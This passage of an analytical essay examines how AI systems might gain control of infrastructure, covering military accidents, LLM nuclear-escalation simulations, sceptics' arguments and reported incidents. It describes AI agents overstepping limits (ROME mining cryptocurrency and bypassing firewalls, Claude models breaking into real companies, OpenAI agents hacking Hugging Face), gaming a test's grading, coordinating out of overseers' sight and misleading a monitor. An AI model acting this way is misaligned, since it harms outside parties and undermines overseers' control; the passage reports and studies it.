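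On either account, the computer processed the data correctly, but the data showed an attack that was not happening. People caught the mistake because they could check the data against another source. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which puts the delay at six minutes rather than eight, leaders decided against retaliation when satellite data did not confirm any missiles. By then the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him. NORAD later changed its procedures to keep training tapes off the main system.

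An AI system could make the same mistake, and Turchin and Denkenberger think people would find it harder to recognise. If one system both read all the sensors and recommended the response, people might have no independent source to check. A system trained in millions of simulated battles might also make the opposite mistake and treat a real battle as another simulation, in which nothing it destroys matters.

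NORAD's computer did not use machine learning, so the alarm is evidence about confusing exercises with reality rather than about training AI systems. The safeguards worked, though with only minutes to spare. But Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that "false alerts of this kind are not a rare occurrence" and that officials had become complacent about them.

### The tank story

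A system can also learn the wrong cue. In a story that AI researchers have told for decades, the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find tanks hidden among trees. It classified all the researchers' photographs correctly, including some they had held back for testing, but failed on new ones. Someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days and the rest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

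The tank story appears to be a legend. The writer Gwern Branwen collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found no record of the original experiment. In some versions the network distinguishes American tanks from Soviet ones, and in some it relies on the time of day or the quality of the film. Researchers did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the 1960s, so the story may have grown out of a real project, or out of a question someone asked about one.

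However, the fault it describes is real. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) found that networks trained on X-rays from some hospitals often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals, this helped them predict the diagnosis without detecting signs of the disease.

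Armed forces are especially exposed to this problem because they have few examples of real enemy attacks to train a system on, and because an enemy will deliberately change its appearance and behaviour. But a recogniser that confuses clouds with tanks would make a weapon fire at the wrong things or at nothing. It could start a takeover only by misleading a more capable system that relied on it.

### The drone that attacked its operator

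At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. Its human operator sometimes told it not to attack a site. In Hamilton's account, the drone killed the operator because those orders kept it from earning points. He said that when its trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give it orders.

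News reports presented this as a simulation that the Air Force had run. The Air Force denied it, and Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken. He had been describing a thought experiment that the Air Force had never tried, though he still considered it "a plausible outcome". The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has behaved this way.

It does show how a score can leave something out. In an invented example, ten sites are worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them.

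| What the drone does | Points for sites | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and attacks every site | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower and attacks every site | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The penalty makes killing the operator a bad choice, but destroying the tower still scores higher than obeying. If the trainers penalised that too, the drone might find another way to avoid receiving orders. Penalising every attack on a forbidden site would work better, provided the penalty applied even if the drone never received the order.

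The scenario also assumes that the drone is allowed to attack unless someone tells it not to. A designer could remove its incentive to cut off its operator by requiring permission for each attack, because the drone would then earn nothing once it lost contact. But armed forces have a reason not to adopt that rule, since an enemy could then disable every drone by jamming the radio link. Their need for systems that keep operating without contact with the people in charge is probably the best argument for treating military training as a separate danger.

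### Language models in simulated crises

Hamilton's drone was imaginary, but researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders or advise them. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated 14 days of interaction among eight imaginary nations, all played by the same model in each run. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested five models, with ten runs for each of three starting situations: calm, an invasion and a cyberattack.

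All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time and explained one with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Nuclear attacks made up at most about 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none.

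These models are now obsolete, and simple instructions may prevent some of the escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average score fell by 57% and it launched no nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. But they tested only one model, which still escalated somewhat, and the method works only if users include the instruction.

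In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. A random accident sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one.

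Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behavior a great deal. When there was no time limit, it usually avoided nuclear weapons and lost all its games against other models. When it faced a deadline, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in every game and won 75% of the time. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it much more restrained than it was. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so he could not fully isolate the effect of time pressure.

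The 95% figure may include games in which nobody fired a weapon, because Payne counted every action at or above a certain level as tactical use, and the higher levels include threats of an all-out strike. The storylines also pushed the models towards aggression, for example by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again.

A larger study found much more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, including 76 about escalation. They varied the country and wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

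Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, got very different results by making a nuclear strike the winning move. Each model advised the leaders of a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics, and they said that these leaders expected to win. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs of every version of the scenario. All three of these recent studies tested GPT-5.2, so its results show how much a model's recommendations depend on the study's design.

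| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Lead a country through a game of about 16 turns on average | Tactical nuclear threshold crossed in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game that a strike would win | Launch recommended in 93% to 100% of runs |

Some of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independently of the other turns, it would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is still far below 64%, so the pressure of the game or Payne's way of counting must also matter.

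The models were inconsistent even when the task stayed the same. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Touchent found that the language of the reasoning could matter too. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it recommended a launch in 93% of runs if told to reason in English but 37% if told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt in English both times.

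These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide on nuclear war, though Payne notes that nobody proposes this. They are weaker evidence for an AI takeover, because the models were playing roles that researchers had given them, and a nuclear war would destroy infrastructure instead of putting an AI in control of it. The researchers also tested commercial models without training them for war, so the studies cannot show what military training would do.

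### Promises of human control

Governments have mostly responded by promising to keep people in charge. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary said they had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

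On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write the text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

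The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. That will probably be before the drafters in Geneva finish the rules, since they will still have about a year left.

A promise of human control may also have little effect in practice. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who rely on an AI adviser may come to carry out its proposals with hardly any thought, leaving the adviser to make the decisions. People had about eight minutes to think after the NORAD alarm. In their classification of AI risks, Turchin and Denkenberger point out that nuclear forces make almost all their decisions in advance because so little time remains after a warning.

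### Narrow, tested and isolated?

Sceptics object that most military AI does one narrow job, that armed forces test it thoroughly before using it, and that they keep their important networks separate from the internet. A program that recognises ships in satellite pictures, for example, cannot take control of a port. The Morris worm reached military sites in 1988 but not classified systems, so isolation has worked before.

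Testing can also work. In 2023 the US research agency DARPA and the Air Force let AI programs fly a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human-piloted fighter. Safety pilots sat in the AI-controlled aircraft, ready to take over, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 test flights, which suggests that it checked the programs extensively.

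But tests can prepare a system for a different kind of war from the one it is used in. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three people. Patriot was not a learning system, but it identified targets automatically and had been in service for years. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that its designers had expected heavy missile attacks. In Iraq it faced only nine missile engagements, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Its largely automatic procedures also encouraged operators to trust the software. Despite these errors, people could still change how they used the batteries.

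Isolating military networks has also failed to keep a malicious program out, despite the military's resources. William Lynn, then the US deputy defence secretary, disclosed in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that an infected flash drive had let one into classified military networks in 2008. The Pentagon reportedly needed about 14 months to remove it. The program never took command of any weapons.

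The claim that military AI is narrow was stronger a few years ago. Jensen and colleagues, like Elbaum and Panter, describe general language models entering national security work. A general model can write plans, read intelligence and run commands on a computer, so a fault in it could affect several jobs at once. These models still mostly give advice, which people can refuse.

Offensive cyber systems fit the sceptics' description least well, because an army cannot isolate a system that has to enter other people's networks. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military* describes an argument by Dubber and Lazar (2025) that such agents are the most urgent military AI threat, even without superintelligence. Like an AI worm, such an agent could copy itself across many computers. Its makers would want it to survive the enemy's attempts to remove it, so they would also struggle to remove it if it misidentified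 the enemy. No one has published a case of a military agent turning on its makers in this way, but secrecy would make such a case hard to find.

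## The view that no route leads to control

Some sceptics think no route would give an AI system control of infrastructure, because control depends on people and institutions as well as on what the system can do. Most of them still expect AI to cause harm through accidents, crime and unfair uses, but believe that people can limit and repair the damage.

### Ability and power

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

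Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important property of an AI system is its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, rather than its intelligence. In their view, people get much of their power from tools, and AI is another tool, so a misbehaving system would face people who have AI of their own. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

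This argument is strongest against the learned-goals route, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to find some way of achieving its goals. A system that is brilliant at mathematics would still need access, money and probably people's cooperation to run a power grid. The philosopher Bales similarly concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that humanity could lose power in the most radical ways only if AI became extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. The argument is weaker against deliberate design and military training, where people supply the power themselves, for example by arming an army's robots from the start.

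*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid progress, compares doubts about "superintelligence" to doubts about whether a machine can be larger than a person. Size can mean length, weight or volume, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. A reader of *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's website, granted that the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, but thought an AI system was more like a group than a person because it can copy itself and share memories. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* added that people must combine different individuals' talents to pursue a large goal, while thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue one together.

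The point about copies is the better reply because it explains how ability could turn into power. But it holds only if the copies can keep running, and their opponents could run copies too.

### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adoption, when people and organisations decide to use the products. They expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because adoption is slowest where errors do the most harm. In an earlier review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as insurance and crime prediction, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because simple models are easier to check. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases when hospitals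 used it.

If power companies are this cautious, a faulty or misaligned system is unlikely to run a grid. Slow adoption is therefore good protection against programming errors and unwanted goals learned in training, wherever a manager or official has to approve the system first. It should also delay military and other official uses, although the 2025 essay treats military AI as a separate concern. It does not protect against a worm, which spreads without anyone's approval, or against criminals who use agents to break in.

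AI companies are another exception. They use their newest models almost immediately, and they depend on data centres, which are infrastructure. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and expects the most important ones to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies.

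These figures show that people quickly start to consult AI, but consulting it doesn't give it control. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. The argument about bold users, however, doesn't depend on the average user. If 99% of 3,000 power companies refused to give an agent access to their controls, 30 would still allow it. Trouble at one of them would be much less serious than the loss of a national grid, but it could come decades before the typical company adopted anything similar.

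### Defences that work whatever the cause

A firewall can block an intruder whether it is a criminal, a worm or a misaligned agent. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to sit outside the model. They consider it very easy to bypass a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and doubt that anyone can fix this. They prefer ordinary security principles such as least privilege, which means giving each program only the access it needs. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, and for catastrophic risks in general they recommend resilience, the ability to withstand a shock and recover from it.

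This argument covers more routes than the others because defenders don't need to know why a system is misbehaving. It is strongest for worms and outside attackers, and weaker when the system's job requires dangerous access, since an agent that legitimately runs a data centre is already behind the firewall. The defences also offer little protection against a coup by the people in charge of them.

Defences also work only if someone puts them in place. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. Many AI safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, while security specialists mostly blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, largely agree with the security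 specialists. They think known security measures for AI agents would have prevented the break-in.

But they admit they were too confident that companies would take such precautions. They also paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now consider cyberattacks an urgent risk because agents can carry them out autonomously, and find it plausible that attackers will gain an advantage over defenders. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they expect control to keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

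The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that control is enough without alignment. It expects AI to begin recursive self-improvement, in which it improves itself, within two to ten years and to become so capable that today's judgements about what it cannot do will no longer apply. If so, success in stopping the agents of 2026 would be little evidence that defences could stop later ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer depends on defenders improving their methods at the same time. The Hugging Face break-in gives some reason to doubt that they will, since OpenAI had not used the methods that already existed.

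### Forecasts that expected too little

Recent experience counts heavily against the expectation that AI will improve slowly, which is one reason some people doubt that a takeover could happen. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

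| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
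| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

The researchers' forecast about mathematics, made in December 2024, was wrong by nearly three decades. Adoption also went faster than most people expected, but 5.7% of work tasks is still a small share. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite this as support for their argument that society would change much more slowly than the technology. Slow adoption is less reassuring about routes to control that need little of it. A worm's success depends on how well it can break into computers, and forecasters underestimated AI's abilities most.

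The normal-technology view has since moved further from expecting slow progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but still think that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. They criticise many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, for assuming that superintelligence would remove those limits. They also criticise people who want to keep existing institutions unchanged. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make the trials faster.

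Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not rely on keeping the models away from dangerous people. They treat alignment as one defence among many and call resilience the most neglected. Their position is more conditional than the claim that no route leads to control, because they think institutions need serious reform to prevent a takeover. Reform could also weaken the sceptics' argument that slow approvals would keep an unreliable agent away from a power grid. The same kind of obstacle delays useful medical tools, so regulators would have to approve those tools faster without also speeding up approval of the agent.

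Critics also doubt that change will stay gradual enough to manage. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may arrive slowly at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project argues that even continuous change can be too steep to manage, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

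### Human motives in software

Another objection is that takeover stories give software the motives of people. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of technologies, present or near-future, and traces talk of thinking machines partly to science fiction. *Why intelligence isn't a thing*, from Eric Drexler's newsletter, argues that "ingrained anthropomorphism" leads much writing on AI safety to assume that advanced AI will change itself as it works, just as people learn while they act. Developers usually train a model first and put it to work afterwards.

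Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, go further and call the idea of rogue AI a contradiction, because it requires a system intelligent enough to overcome every obstacle but unable to see that its instructions have become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would stop and question the instructions. They describe language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their context has begun and cannot step outside it. On this account, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no plans of their own.

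The objection applies mainly to learned goals, especially to stories in which an AI wants to survive or dominate. It does not apply to deliberate design, where a person supplies the motive, or to worms, which need no motive. It may strengthen the case for worrying about programming errors, because a system that cannot recognise an absurd instruction would carry on after someone reversed a sign in its objective.

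Most of this view also fails to refute Omohundro and Bostrom's argument, because Omohundro's chess robot does not need human feelings to resist being switched off. A model could understand what people meant by an instruction and still do what its training had rewarded. And a plot extender could continue a dangerous plot, much as Kutasov and colleagues think Claude did in the blackmail tests.

Still, the objection does cast doubt on lasting control. If a model only continues the story in front of it, a change of context might end a harmful plan, and to hold infrastructure for months the system would need a plan that survived many such changes. Butterick (2026), a programmer and lawyer who is suing AI companies, rejects the idea that AI has human motives but still sees a danger. In *Big AI to humanity*, he calls the fear of malignant machines the "Skynet fallacy", after the computer system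 in the *Terminator* films. But he thinks a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from malignant AI, and he accepts that agents are already breaking out of containment.

### Attention and present harms

In *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, Grossman (2026) writes that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying but that none involves "a digital demon that kills us all". In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" the debate about AI in September 2026, as they have about once a year since 2023. Sinha argues that talk of superintelligent beings misdirects public concern and hinders effective laws. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball attributes the extinction story to the AI industry.

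Even if all this is right, it doesn't make any route less likely. A warning can benefit the industry and still be true, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to halt the industry's work, give the same warning. The argument is about priorities, and it is strongest where a measure against takeover would make something else worse. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that defending against superintelligence would mean concentrating control over AI in a few hands. That could increase inequality, and it would also give an aspiring dictator the kind of advantage that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Making powerful AI widely available avoids this danger but helps people who want to build a worm or a destructive agent.

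Other measures involve no such conflict. Better security would make hospitals and power companies harder to attack, both for today's criminals and for a future AI. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) argues that refusing to discuss more advanced AI also has a political drawback, because the American left has largely done so and left the debate to the right.

### What would change the sceptics' minds

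To test whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that it would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If these predictions clearly failed, that would undermine their claim that people with ordinary tools can match AI at the skills that bring power. *AI is not normal technology* argues that both predictions are already failing or soon will.

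Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has improved rapidly, and its performance on long, open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests with newer models to get early warning if AI becomes able to do this research.

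After the incidents of 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still believe what they call the continuity hypothesis, that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do serious harm. They think the Hugging Face break-in supports it, because the agents were bad at hiding their traces and the public reacted strongly to fairly small harms. By the same reasoning, a severe attack by agents that had given no earlier warning would count heavily against it. Such an attack is somewhat easier to imagine given Lindsey's finding that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, although a model that hides its reasoning may still leave plenty of evidence on the computers it breaks into.

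## Does an accident produce a breakdown or purposeful action?

When ordinary software fails, it usually does less than before. The alarm program in Ohio froze, and the Morris worm crashed many of the machines it reached. If accidents with AI systems are always breakdowns, only malicious design can lead to a takeover, because someone has to give the system an aim and the means to pursue it. Bugs, faulty training and military mishaps would cause outages that engineers could repair. But if an accident can leave a capable agent pursuing something its owners don't want, the other routes matter as much as malicious design.

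OpenAI's reversed sign changed what a model aimed for without making it less capable, but that model could only write text. Since the end of 2025, developers have disclosed several accidents involving agents that could run commands on real computers. The agents differed in how long they kept going, how they dealt with obstacles, and whether they were still doing their assigned task.

### ROME's cryptocurrency mining

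A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an open-source agent for programming and other multi-step tasks. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the team trained it partly by reinforcement learning in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep an agent from affecting other systems.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. They included attempts to reach other parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations kept returning at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the violations occurred during episodes in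 which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the actions that set off the alarms.

In one case, ROME connected to an outside computer in a way that can get around a firewall. It also mined cryptocurrency on processors the team had set aside for training. Its tasks didn't require either activity, and nothing in its instructions mentioned them.

The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools by itself. The phrase recalls Omohundro's prediction that systems with almost any aim would try to acquire resources, but the team does not identify an aim that the mining served. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a way to achieve a high score. That is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that the tasks did not require mining, and mining took computing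 power away from the training. The article also says it is unclear what triggered the mining, and suggests that ROME's training data may have included examples. A model trained on descriptions of people mining on spare processors could repeat the steps without having the goal of making money.

The team's account leaves out how many episodes involved mining, how long they lasted and where the money would have gone. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. Mining takes several correct steps in a row, so ROME had not simply broken down, but the evidence that it had a purpose is weak.

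### Claude on the open internet

Anthropic has published far more about four accidents with its Claude models. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking skill in which the model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

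No one noticed the incidents until Anthropic began looking for them. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, and two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 test runs. Within a day it found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, while gathering material for outside investigators, Anthropic found records that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other case as serious as these four.

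The four incidents comprise seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not get the flag from its target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and copied user data; in the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
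| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that relied on a public software registry | Published a harmful package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database with credentials that one of them leaked | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
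| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by accident and could not end the task | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It ran out of its allowance of text |

These models kept working after their exercises went wrong. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions and spent most of the session trying to publish its package. When one way of getting the account it needed failed, it tried another, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number.

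The damage was limited. The registry removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new packages to check them. But the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Claude needed no special skill to get online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's incident, in which the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet.

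### Operational failure or misalignment?

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The models had followed instructions that misled them about where they were, and Anthropic saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own. It was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped without prompting.

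After a longer investigation, Anthropic reached a harsher judgement and decided that it had trusted what the models wrote about their own beliefs too much. It now blames two faults as well as the misconfiguration: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

The main evidence comes from Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

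Anthropic also restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the package, and changed what it saw. With stronger signs that the system was real, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as often as before. It stopped taking the original route only when it saw a plain statement that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of attempts.

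A mistaken belief does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did, because changing what it wrote about the target barely changed its actions. Its tendency to continue what it had started seems to have mattered more. When Anthropic reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns in between.

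Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. In follow-up questioning, 89% of its answers described the company as real, but 75% also claimed that it had permission to be there. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, its answers always acknowledged that nobody had. Adding a notice that forbade access reduced how often it interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator reduced this to zero.

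Even the research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring after Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had recognised a real company. In these replays, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if a model that continues past the first ten actions tends to keep going, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

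Anthropic replayed the moment when the same model's target disappeared, this time with instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty. The model abandoned the task every time, within four turns. During the real incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. An agent that wanted access to other people's computers for its own purposes would have had no reason to quit. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to escape oversight.

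The two judgements can both be right. The misconfiguration let the models get online, and faults in their reasoning kept them going when they should have stopped. Either a properly sealed test or a more cautious model would probably have prevented the harm.

Training may account for some of the difference between models. Anthropic left some tasks out of Mythos 5's training that were deliberately impossible and that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It had worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and the version without them was easier to use. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was probably a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1, and a version with more of this kind of training averaged about 2.8. Anthropic still cannot fully explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its other models.

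It then built simulated exercises like the ones that had gone wrong and counted how often each model did something severely harmful, such as planting a harmful package, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to how often it would occur in normal use. In every harmful run, the model had also said, correctly this time, that at least part of the situation was fake.

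Anthropic did nearly all of this analysis itself. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to records and permission to question Anthropic's staff. An outside view would be especially useful because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the incident afterwards, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it.

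### The attack on Hugging Face

Each of Claude's runs involved a single agent, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first sign of this to 12 May 2026, when an agent in training left a note in a shared store of software, asking other agents for a missing file. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they turned the store into a message board, and some found a way onto the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but when the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage in July, the people who dealt with it did not understand its significance. They rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests.

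By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board.

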